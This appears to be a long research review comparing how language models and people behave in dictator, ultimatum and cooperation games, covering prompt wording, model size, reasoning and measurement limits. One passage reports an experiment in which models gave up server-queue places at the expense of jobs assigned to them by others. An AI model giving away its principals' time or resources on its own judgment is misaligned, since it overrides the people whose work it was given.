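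Half was a common answer for GPT-4 throughout the study. It gave half as dictator, offered half in the ultimatum game, usually invested half in the trust game, and most often put half of its money into a shared pot in the public goods game. An attraction to conspicuous numbers could explain these choices, but it explains GPT-4's play as the banker in the trust game less well. When GPT-4 held $150 from a $50 investment, it most often returned the $50 plus half of the profit, for a total of $100, rather than $75, which was half of the money it held. Arriving at $100 requires separating the investor's original money from the profit, which suggests a rule about fair shares, at least in that game.

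### Four later models and the same people

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared four later models with the same human data. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller ones, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers collected 100 valid answers from each model in each of five roles, including the dictator.

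GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave significantly more than people in the dictator game, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-4o gave $50 every time, as GPT-4 had. Llama's giving did not differ significantly from people's. Llama and Qwen are nearly the same size, so size alone can't explain why Qwen gave significantly more than people and Llama didn't.

Llama could still have been somewhat more generous than people. If its gifts varied about as much as its decisions did across the five roles, the standard deviation of the gifts was about $22. With 100 answers, the standard error of the mean gift would be about $2.20, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of three or four dollars.

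Wang and colleagues also measured how much each model's decisions varied. They divided the standard deviation in each role by the range of possible choices, then averaged the results over the five roles. The third column below shows the number of roles in which each model failed their version of the Turing test.

| Player | Gave more than people as dictator | Spread of decisions | Roles failed |
|---|---|---|---|
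| People | – | 0.231 | – |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.054 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | 0.030 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.110 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no significant difference | 0.218 | 2 |

The model whose spread came closest to people's therefore failed the test most often, while GPT-4o, with about a quarter of the human spread, passed it every time. Wang and colleagues interpret the results as showing that more advanced models can behave like humans and less capable ones fall short. But the test favors consistent models whose usual answer is common among people, so part of GPT-4o's advantage may come from how little its answers vary.

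A wide spread isn't necessarily humanlike either, since a program that picked random amounts between $0 and $100 would have a spread of about 0.29, which is more than people have. The models also ran at different temperatures, because Wang and colleagues used each developer's default. DeepSeek had the lowest, 0.3, which probably accounts for some of its consistency. But temperature can't explain why Llama varied so much more than GPT-4o, because Llama's temperature was lower (0.6, compared with 1 for GPT-4o).

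The two studies also differ in what counts as passing. Wang and colleagues pass a model if it wins or ties in more than half of its comparisons. This is fairly lenient, since a random person in Mei and colleagues' data wins or ties about 61% of the time. GPT-3.5 won or tied about 55% of the time across all the games, so it failed under Mei and colleagues' standard but would have passed under Wang and colleagues'.

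In a second version, Wang and colleagues had the models pick from 21 options, in steps of $5 for the dictator game, instead of naming any amount. This significantly changed the decisions in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role, so the answer format alone could change how the models compare with people.

### The limits of the human pool

The human average is very precise because so many people played, but the players aren't necessarily representative of people in general. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the data come from students and that later work should include other people. The classroom setting may also have affected the results. Students learning about self-interest in an economics class might keep more than they otherwise would, while students who expect to discuss the game with classmates might give more.

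Mei and colleagues don't report whether the players received money, and payment made a difference in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' £5 experiment. GPT-3.5 gave 35% on average, which is more than the students' 26% but less than the 41% given by the unpaid British players in that experiment. GPT-4 gave more than either group, by 24 points over the students and 9 over the unpaid players. The stakes and instructions differed, so these comparisons are only a rough guide, but they show that even a sample of tens of thousands of people can be the wrong benchmark.

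### One respondent or a population

As Mei and colleagues note, a chatbot's 30 sessions are repeated answers from one respondent, so GPT-4's lack of variation is not evidence that it differs from an individual human. About one in five of the students gave half, and a person who always gave half would not be unusual.

This narrowness matters much more when one model makes decisions for many people, or stands in for them in research. By the estimates above, if 1,000 recipients were each paired with a different student dictator, about 340 would get nothing and about 210 would get $50. If GPT-4 made all 1,000 decisions, every recipient would get $50. In the University of Michigan's announcement of the study, Wadley warns that this limits the chatbots' use where the diversity of human preferences is crucial, such as in product design and policymaking.

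The Turing test can't detect this problem because it compares only one decision from each side at a time. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with five families of models and the same human data, used a measure that can detect it, the Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions. This distance is never smaller than the difference between the two means, so for GPT-4 in the dictator game it is at least $24.32, or about 24% of the endowment, even though GPT-4 beats a random person in the Turing test.

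Some of the narrowness comes from using the same prompt every time. *Using Language Models to Decipher the Motivation Behind Human Behaviors* (Xie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model can produce the full range of human behavior in such games if researchers vary the prompt. But to imitate a population this way, researchers have to decide how often to use each prompt. If they choose the prompts so that 34% of the simulated dictators keep everything, that figure comes from the human data, not the model.

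## Model size: four OpenAI models offered tokens to keep or share

Llama and Qwen gave different amounts even though they are nearly the same size, but size might still matter among models from one developer. The earliest evidence is from December 2022, when Johnson and Obradovich had four OpenAI models play the dictator game (*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*). From smallest to largest, the models were text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-003 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci below). OpenAI has since retired all four, but the experiment included a control that is still useful.

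### Choosing alone

A gift is altruistic only if the giver values what they give up. Experimenters can assume that people value money, since nearly everyone would rather have ten dollars than seven, but it is much less safe to assume that a language model values tokens. A model that gives away three of its ten tokens might be acting like someone who cares about the recipient, or it might be indifferent to tokens or have misunderstood the question.

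Johnson and Obradovich also had each model choose its own payoff with no other player involved. The payoffs were tokens, which OpenAI's customers pay for. If a model leaves tokens behind even when nobody else would get them, then leaving some for the other player in the dictator game isn't evidence of generosity.

Davinci took the largest possible payoff in 92% of trials. The other three did so in only 16–19%.

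The question came in an "accept" form and a "refuse" form. The researchers' regressions imply that, at low stakes, Babbage maximized its payoff about 40% of the time in the accept form and less than 1% of the time in the refuse form. Curie did so about 2% of the time in the accept form and about 34% in the refuse form. If these two models were choosing by payoff, the form of the question should not have mattered this much. Davinci also did better in the refuse form (96%, compared with 74%), but it maximized its payoff most of the time in both, and did so more often when more tokens were at stake.

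The models sometimes repeated the prompt, listed a long series of numbers or wrote muddled text instead of making a choice. Johnson and Obradovich excluded those replies, which left 1,980 usable answers from Davinci but only 731 from Ada. If both models got the same number of questions, at least 63% of Ada's answers were unusable.

### What the four models gave

Davinci's median gift was 29.8% of the endowment, close to the human mean of 28%. The other three models had medians of about 1% or less, and their most common gift was a single token.

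These medians make the difference look larger than it was. The regressions also allow one to work out the mean gifts:

| Model | Maximized when alone | Median gift | Mean gift to another model | Mean gift to a human experimenter or a charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 16–19% | about 1% or less | 2% | 1% |
| Babbage | 16–19% | about 1% or less | 21% | 20% |
| Curie | 16–19% | about 1% or less | 18% | 19% |
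| Davinci | 92% | 29.8% | 33% | 23% |

Babbage, like the other two smaller models, mostly gave either almost nothing or almost everything, so its mean is far above its median. If nearly all of its gifts were at one of those extremes, it gave everything away in about a fifth of its games, compared with about 5% of people, so calling it selfish would be odd. Davinci was the only model whose giving depended significantly on the recipient, and it gave less to the experimenter or a charity than to another model.

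### Competence and giving rose together

It is tempting to conclude that larger models are more generous. But the larger model was also the only one that reliably understood the task, and misunderstanding affects gifts too. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, warn that researchers who assume a model makes no mistakes will read its mistakes as preferences. For one-off decisions, they assume that the probability of choosing option *a* out of *n* options is

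*P*(*a*) = (1 − ε) × exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*)) + ε/*n*

where the sum runs over every option *b*. *U* is how much the model values an option, and λ (they write β) is how closely its choices follow those values. The lapse rate ε is how often it picks at random.

Suppose a model divides ten tokens, values only its own, and keeps all ten unless it lapses. If it lapses in 60% of games and gives away five tokens on average in those games, its mean gift is 0.6 × 5 = 3 tokens, or 30%. That is about what people give, even though the model has no concern for the recipient.

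In the payoff-only task, where it could take anything from zero to ten tokens for itself, the same model, choosing at random in 60% of trials, would take all ten in only about 45% of them (0.4 + 0.6/11). Davinci took all ten in 92%, which implies that it answered at random in 8 or 9% of trials. If it did so equally often in the dictator game, random answers would account for only about four percentage points of its giving, which averaged 23–33%. So simple random error doesn't explain Davinci's gifts.

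Errors can also make a model look selfish. A model that writes "1" whenever it doesn't understand the task will seem to give almost nothing, and the smaller models' most common gift was one token. Their gifts are therefore weak evidence of either generosity or selfishness. Only one of the four models made gifts worth interpreting, so the results can't show a trend with size.

The models also differed in version, as the suffixes 001 and 003 show, and in training. OpenAI had trained Davinci with reinforcement learning on human ratings, but had trained the three smaller models only to imitate good answers. Even if all four had understood the task, Davinci's larger gifts could have come from its post-training rather than its size.

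### What a clean test of size needs

A clean test would compare several sizes from one family and one generation, with the same post-training, temperature and reasoning setting. It would use several wordings of the game, and it would include only models that pass a payoff-only control. (It might turn out that the smallest models never pass, in which case the question of how generous they are has no good answer.)

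Two papers already use parts of this design. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) compares four large models with four smaller ones of the same generation and controls for family, so that differences in generosity between developers' models aren't mistaken for effects of size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. It finds that the distance between models' and people's judgments in moral dilemmas is proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so a tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%. The pattern held after controlling for family.

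That study didn't measure giving, and its implications for the dictator game aren't obvious. Many chat models give more than people do, so if larger models were closer to people here too, they would give less than smaller ones.

The closest thing to a clean test of social behavior is by Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, who ran twelve open-weight models through a set of games. These included four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with its optional reasoning mode switched off, and two of the older Qwen2.5. In the dictator game, none of the twelve models' average giving matched the human average of 28% to within five percentage points. The comparison by size comes from other games:

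| Model (billions of parameters) | Distance from people in the 11–20 game | Ultimatum offer | First contribution to a shared pot | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4) | 0.64 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.58 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 (14) | 0.22 | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen3 (32) | 0.06 | 49% | 15% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.17 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 0.22 | 40% | 57% | 100% |

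The 11–20 game mostly tests strategic thinking. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets a bonus of 20 points. Qwen3's choices become steadily more like people's as model size increases.

Generosity follows no such pattern. In the shared-pot game, each point a player contributes returns 0.4 points to each of the four players, so the contributor loses 0.6 points and the other three gain 1.2 in total. As model size increases, first contributions fall in Qwen3 and rise in Qwen2.5. Ultimatum offers fall and then recover in Qwen3, but only fall in Qwen2.5. This is decent evidence against a general rule that larger models are either more or less generous.

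It is weaker evidence about dictator games, because players in these other games have strategic reasons to be nice. Abels and colleagues also found that preferences estimated from simple choice tasks, including divisions of money, don't consistently predict what models do in games like the shared pot. Small changes of format can also have a larger effect than model size. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 cooperated 58 points less, whereas the gap between it and the 32-billion version is only 10 points.

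Direct comparisons of giving don't show a clear pattern either. According to Rambler's *Нейросети оказались «альтруистичнее» людей в финансовых вопросах*, a Russian news report, researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm had ten models play the dictator game, and the most generous were Qwen and GPT-4-mini, a small model, as its name suggests. In Ma's (2024) study of persona instructions, behavior varied widely between models, again without a clear pattern.

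A newer model has failed much the same competence check that Ada, Babbage and Curie failed in 2022. In one version of the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf guaranteed the responder 40 points for refusing an offer, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 still accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points. This makes its generosity in other games hard to interpret.

Only one of the twelve models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, refused and accepted where the payoffs required. It was one of the smaller models but the only one trained to reason. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, likewise found that models chose more consistently when they reasoned before answering. Models that didn't reason often failed basic tests of rational choice, so the researchers estimated preferences only for models that reasoned, mainly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Reasoning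 can make a model more competent without making it larger, which suggests a way to separate the two explanations. But reasoning may also change how much a model gives for reasons other than competence, so the test would still need the payoff-only control.

### Do tokens give a model something to lose?

A more basic objection, which applies to models of every size, is that giving money away is no sacrifice for a language model because money means nothing to it. The Perm researchers make this point about their own results. They think models have no preferences, emotions or motives of their own, and that it is more accurate to speak of behavior that looks altruistic.

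Johnson and Obradovich tried to answer the objection by using tokens bought for the model's use. Tokens have more to do with what a language model does than dollars do, but the connection is weak, since the text a model reads and writes is usually for somebody else. Buying the tokens makes the researchers' promise true, but it doesn't give the model a stake in the outcome, because the model has no account to save tokens in and its parameters are the same whether it keeps ten or none. The model also can't tell from the prompt whether anyone will really buy them.

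The payoff-only task is a better reply to the objection that tokens may do a model no good. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, and when nobody else was involved, Davinci chose the option with the most tokens in 92% of trials. When there was a recipient, it gave some away. So the presence of a recipient changed its choices, whether or not it benefits from tokens.

The task can't show that the model experienced a loss. Davinci may have learned from its training text that people offered something for free tend to take all of it, and that people asked to share tend to give some away. It would then pass the control and give about 30% even with nothing at stake for it. *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models*, the title Johnson and Obradovich used when they published the work in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, is compatible with this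 reading. The earlier title described "an artificially intelligent agent".

A more convincing stake is something the model needs for a task it is already carrying out. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, jobs to run on a shared server that had just enough capacity to finish them before a deadline. A second AI agent then arrived and couldn't make any progress unless the first paused or canceled some of its jobs. Models sometimes gave up places in the queue at the expense of their own work, and Grok 4.3 did so most often.

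In another experiment, Claude monitored conversations between agents and could intervene when one was abusive to another. The researchers told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it did. In three of the six conversations, this number affected Claude's decision. It always intervened when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose toward 200. This suggests that Claude gave some weight to the unreviewed conversations.

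These sacrifices are more meaningful than giving up tokens, because developers train models to complete tasks. But the jobs on the server belong to whoever assigned them, so a model that gives up its place is partly giving away somebody else's time. Cassel and colleagues also caution that the behavior may come from a general habit of helpfulness or an assumption that the agents share a goal, rather than from concern for the other agent.

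## Eight model families given the same neutral instructions

Most of the experiments so far used only one or a few wordings of the game, so it is hard to tell a model's usual behavior from the effect of a particular prompt. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models from eight companies the same ten wordings. The models differed a good deal in how much they gave, but the system prompt, the sum to be split and even the name of the currency also changed how much some of them gave.

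### The ten wordings and what varied around them

The researchers wrote the ten wordings by hand and tried to keep them neutral. One tells the model that it has $10 and continues, "Decide how to distribute them between you and a participant." The researchers ran each wording ten times at temperature 1, for up to 100 answers per model in each setting.

In the standard setting, the stake was $10 and the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, with eight versions of each. The system prompts included an empty one, three very short ones, and four long ones from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products. Some of the amounts had 10 or 20 decimal places. The units included several currencies, liters of water and kilograms of rice.

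They changed only one of these at a time, so the results don't show whether, for example, a long system prompt has the same effect when the stake is large.

Even a neutral wording can suggest an answer. The word "distribute" suggests that both sides should get something, and a model might keep more if told that it could choose to give away some of its money. Ten wordings from one research team could share a bias like this, and averaging over them wouldn't remove it.

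### Turning free text into numbers

Einwiller and colleagues let the models answer freely, whereas Brookins and DeBacker had asked GPT-3.5 for only a number. In a second call, Einwiller's team gave each model its own answer and asked it to report how much it had kept and given, or that it had refused to decide. They dropped refusals and reports with an invalid format or values.

This method measures some models less accurately than others. A model that writes confusing answers may also be bad at reading them, and its mistakes then look like preferences.

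Suppose a model splits $10 equally in 80 of 100 answers, and keeps $7 and gives $3 in the other 20. Its average gift is $4.60. If the model confuses the amounts kept and given when it reads ten of those 20 answers, ten gifts of $3 become gifts of $7, and the average rises to $5. The model then seems to give half on average and occasionally more than half.

The same mistake doesn't change an equal split, because both amounts are $5, so it can't explain why a model's recorded answers are nearly always equal splits. It is most likely to affect unequal results, whether a model seems to give away most of its money or keep it.

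Dropping answers can also bias the results. If a model refuses more often under some wordings than others, its average mostly reflects the wordings it answered more often.

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) used a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, to read every model's answers, and checked its readings against human ones. A separate reader also makes mistakes, but every model's answers are read by the same one.

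### What the eight models gave

Einwiller and colleagues describe the results mainly through plots of the distributions, so the table gives patterns instead of averages.

| Model | Company | Usual behavior |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (0324 version) | DeepSeek | Equal split, with very little variation |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | Equal split, with very little variation |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Equal split, but more generous with some system prompts |
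| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | Equal split, but somewhat erratic |
| Grok 3 mini (beta) | xAI | Often gave more than half, erratic |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | Often gave more than half, erratic |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | Often gave more than half |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | Kept more than half more often than the others |

Qwen was selfish only compared with the other models. Wang and colleagues had tested a Qwen model of the same version and size, and it gave significantly more than their human players did.

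The gifts of more than half are the most surprising result, because few people give that much. Neither inequality aversion nor the appeal of half as an obvious choice explains them, since in the ordinary game a dictator who gives more than half ends up with less money and less equal payoffs than one who gives exactly half.

An altruist could give 70%, but only one who values the recipient's payoff more than their own. In the square-root formula that Mei and colleagues used, that gift implies a weight of about 0.40 on the dictator's own payoff and 0.60 on the recipient's. A simpler explanation is that the model has no use for money and doesn't treat giving it up as a cost. Einwiller and colleagues mention a lack of self-interest as one possibility, along with biases from training and a tendency to fall back on fairness as a safe answer, but their experiment can't distinguish between these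 explanations.

DeepSeek and Claude come closest to showing a trained disposition, since they split equally across ten wordings and a range of amounts and units. But no version included a multiplier, so a model that simply defaults to answering "half" would have been just as consistent.

### What changed the gifts

Short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini, GPT and Llama, and Grok's long prompt had a similar effect on those three. Claude's long prompt had no significant effect on any model, so length alone can't explain the increases.

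(The paper contradicts itself on two models. It lists DeepSeek and Llama among those that became more generous under DeepSeek's system prompt, but elsewhere it describes DeepSeek as stable in all settings and Llama as not significantly affected by system prompts.)

Nobody has yet shown which parts of the long prompts affect how much a model gives. The prompts differ in tone and content, and product prompts often tell the model which assistant it is, so Gemini with Grok's prompt may partly be acting as Grok. Removing one passage at a time would help identify which parts matter. Because the prompt affects giving, a model tested with "You are a helpful assistant" may also give a different amount from the same model inside a company's own chatbot.

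The amount mattered most for Gemini, which gave a much larger share when the stake was larger. People, who unlike Gemini lose real money when they give, tend to give a smaller share as the stake grows. The drop was slight in the pooled experiments but large in the Bangladeshi villages, where dictators could give away months of income.

Gemini's pattern isn't typical of language models either. Pot size had no meaningful effect on any of the models Cook and colleagues tested. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. In the ultimatum game, only Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from Google, steadily lowered its offers as the stake rose from 20 to 200,000 rupees.

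Changing the unit usually also changes the value of the stake. Ten bitcoins are worth far more than ten dollars, and ten liters of water are worth far less, so a model could reasonably treat them differently. "BTC" and "Bitcoin" mean the same thing, so comparing them avoids this problem. Gemini was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", a difference that no theory of fairness or altruism would predict.

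Such effects of presentation alone may be the exception. In the repeated games that Bin Tareaf ran, presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content, such as moral language or a different persona.

### How a ranking can reverse

Cook and colleagues' results show that wording affects some models more than others, so researchers can't reliably rank the models with a single prompt. They used two descriptions of the same game. In the first-person version, the pot "must be divided between us," meaning the model and the user. The third-person version describes a Player A and a Player B and asks the model to be Player A. The percentages below come from their regressions, for prompts that didn't ask for a reason.

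| Model | Developer | Offer, first person | Offer, third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | Microsoft | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | AllenAI | 51% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral AI | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 0% | 0% |

Phi 4 is 25 points more generous than Mistral Small 3.2 in the first-person version but 6 points less generous in the third-person version, even though the payoffs are identical and the model decides as the dictator in both. A researcher who used only the first-person version would conclude that Phi 4 is much more generous.

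In a third version, the model advised Player A instead of playing. Phi 4 recommended giving 52% and Mistral 6%. But advising is a different task from playing, because the model doesn't keep any of the money itself.

How many wordings would a stable ranking need? Suppose the gap between two models averages Δ points over all reasonable wordings, and varies from one wording to the next with a standard deviation of σ. If a researcher picks *w* wordings at random and makes many calls with each, the measured gap has a standard error of σ/√*w*. To put the two models in the right order 95% of the time, the researcher needs

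*w* ≥ (1.645 × σ/Δ)²

If each model's giving varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the example in the first section, and the two models vary independently, σ is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points.

Ranking eight models is harder because all seven pairs of adjacent models must be in the right order. Splitting the 5% risk of error evenly among those pairs raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.45.

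| True gap between neighbors | Wordings needed for two models | Wordings needed for eight models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 6 | about 12 |
| 5 points | about 22 | about 48 |
| 2 points | about 136 | about 300 |

With ten wordings, a reliable ranking of all eight models would require each to differ from the next by about 11 points, which would put the most and least generous about 77 points apart. Most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested centered on an equal split. Their data can support broad contrasts, such as Gemini giving more than Qwen, but not a full ranking.

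These numbers depend on the assumed 10 points, which may be too low for some models. The gap between Phi 4 and Mistral changed by 31 points between the two wordings above. The formula also assumes a random sample of wordings, and ten near-paraphrases provide less information than ten independent descriptions of the game.

Dong and colleagues wrote 40 descriptions for each of seven tasks and tested whether a model's behavior under some of them predicted its behavior under a new one. They used a simple formula that predicts the model's choice from the numbers in the game, such as the stake. They then compared a formula fitted on other descriptions with one fitted on the new description. Their measure runs from 0, if the two formulas perform identically, to 1, if their results don't overlap at all.

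The average distance was 0.525 in the dictator game and 0.052 in a choice between lotteries, so a model's giving depends more on the description than its choices between lotteries do. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reduce the distance in the dictator game.

But the measure sorts predictions into narrow bins, so small shifts can produce a large distance, and 0.525 doesn't mean that gifts moved by half the stake. Across all seven tasks, the formulas fitted on other descriptions had prediction errors only about 1–3% larger on average.

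### One model does not represent a company

Einwiller and colleagues call their models "Claude," "Gemini" and so on, but they tested only one model from each company, so the results may not apply to a company's other models. Several of the models were small or already old by November 2025. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of a generation from early 2024, and Mixtral 8x7B dates from late 2023.

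Other models from the same companies behave very differently. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick belong to the same generation, yet in Cook and colleagues' third-person version one offered 45% and the other 2%. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, while Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave away more than half. DeepSeek-V3 hardly moved from an equal split, but DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game. (The last two contrasts also involve different prompts, so the choice of model may not account for all of the difference.)

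The largest comparison within companies comes from games of cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Whether OpenAI's or Google's models cooperated more depended on which models were compared. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, but OpenAI's later GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%.

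Affonso nevertheless concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability does. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. But its two smaller Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time. Different opponents may explain part of that gap, because the larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the Haiku models also played against other language models.

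Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most generous dictators in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment and one of the least cooperative models in Affonso's. Affonso's games give players strategic reasons to cooperate or not, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to call the model generous in general.

Two comparisons include models released in 2026, though neither uses the standard dictator game. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on short scenarios in which they could give or keep. It calibrated the scenarios separately for each model, so the results can't show which model gives most.

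Cassel and colleagues tested five models in the same situations, and their ranking changed with what they were offering. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were the most willing to give up places in the server queue but had the two lowest average scores across all seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score and was the most likely to comfort an agent that had received hostile comments, which Grok almost never did.

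The models' behavior also depended on the recipient. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. Within a single setting, changing only the recipient could change how often a model helped by up to 75 percentage points.

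## Reasoning models and instructions that point out the payoff

Under neutral instructions, most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested gave half or more of the money, and most of those in Cook and colleagues' experiments gave close to half. Nearly all of these were ordinary chat models. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, usually give less. Some models also give less when told that doing so would earn them more, and one reasoning model then gives almost nothing.

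### The same developers' models with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, comparing five ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. In its dictator game, the model has 100 points, its partner has none, and the model decides how many to give. The prompt adds that everything else is uncertain, including "preferable strategies" and future interaction, so it doesn't quite rule out the partner returning the favor. Each model played 100 times.

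| Developer | Gift without reasoning | Gift with reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49.6% (GPT-4o) | 42.0% (o1) | −7.6 points |
| Anthropic | 41.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 32.1% (same model, extended thinking on) | −8.9 points |
| Google | 47.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 29.7% (Flash Thinking) | −17.6 points |
| DeepSeek | 48.8% (DeepSeek-V3) | 27.6% (DeepSeek-R1) | −21.2 points |
| Alibaba | 50.0% (Qwen3-30B) | 9.9% (same model, thinking on) | −40.1 points |

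All five differences are statistically significant, but that alone doesn't mean much, since 100 calls to one model are not 100 subjects. All five also go in the same direction, which would happen by chance about one time in 16 if reasoning had no consistent effect (counting five increases as well as five decreases).

The Anthropic and Alibaba comparisons are the cleanest because each tests one model with and without reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart, and o1 had much more training, so reasoning may not be the only difference between them. Li and Shirado assume that models from one family share most of their training. Even in the two cleanest comparisons, the size of the effect varies widely, from 9 points for Claude to 40 for Qwen.

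On average, the five ordinary models gave 47% and the five reasoning models gave 28%. The reasoning models' average matches the human average in Engel's pooled data, but their individual gifts look much less like people's. DeepSeek-R1's gifts had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, so it gave a bit over a quarter nearly every time, which few people do.

The published figures also show that reasoning changed the models in different ways. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16% of its games and 42% on average, so its other gifts must have averaged 50% (0.42/0.84). If those gifts were all equal splits, the standard deviation would be 18.3 points, which is the figure Li and Shirado report. So o1 almost always gave either half or nothing, and half remained by far its most common gift.

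DeepSeek-R1 can't have mixed zeros and equal splits, because a mixture with its average would have a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is higher than R1's. It must have settled on a gift smaller than half. Qwen's figures are close to those of a mixture of four fifths zeros and one fifth equal splits. A recipient would notice the difference between these patterns, but any of them could lower the average from one half to a third.

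The reasoning models also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma and in a shared-pot game, though the size of the drop again varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 95% to 16%, while Claude's fell from 100% to 96%.

### Ten models told that giving less earns more

Polachek and colleagues tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with instructions that come close to recommending selfishness. They first asked the model to respond "as if you are human." Later in the prompt, they explained that a proposer who wants as much money as possible "should offer the minimum possible amount to the receiver," and repeated the point in other words. The model had to reply with only a number.

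The advice comes from an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and co-authors ran in villages in northeast India. They wanted to see how people respond to low offers, so they wrote instructions that would encourage them. Polachek and colleagues adapted those instructions to the dictator game.

The study used five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees and told the model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees. It called each model 150 times for each combination, for a total of 1,500 dictator decisions per model, although GPT-3.5 gave only 1,256 usable answers. The averages below weight the five stakes equally.

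| Model | Average dictator gift | Lowest and highest average at any stake | Average ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48–50% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 43–48% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 20–50% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 25–47% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 13–47% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 13–34% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 6–21% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 0.5–14% | 2% |
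| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 0–10% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | almost 0% | 0–0.1% | 4% |

(Two of the names may be wrong. The paper's own list of model identifiers has GPT-5 where the text has GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 where it has Opus 4.1.)

The shares the models give cover almost the whole range from nothing to half, and two Claude models differ by 38 percentage points. Some models also give very different shares at different stakes, in ways that are hard to explain as an attitude to money. GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 rupees and 47% of 200,000 rupees.

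Sonnet 4.5's 1,500 decisions are probably just ten answers, each repeated 150 times. It gave 20% in all 300 calls at 2,000 rupees, and 50% in all 300 calls at each of three other stakes. At the fifth stake, 20,000 rupees, it gave 35% on average, with the standard error that an even mixture of 20% and 50% would produce. Half of those calls mentioned the 493 rupees, so Sonnet probably gave 50% in one case and 20% in the other.

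The paper also gives a human average of 0.19 and counts four models as consistently more generous than people. Both findings come from the ultimatum game, in which the villagers had to worry that the other player would refuse. Nobody in the Indian experiment played the dictator game, so there is no human benchmark for the models' gifts in that game.

Engel's 28% is a poor substitute, because most of the dictators in that average weren't given instructions recommending the minimum. People usually give less as dictators than in an ultimatum game, so human dictators with these instructions might well give less than 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 22% is slightly below Engel's average and would be slightly above that guess.

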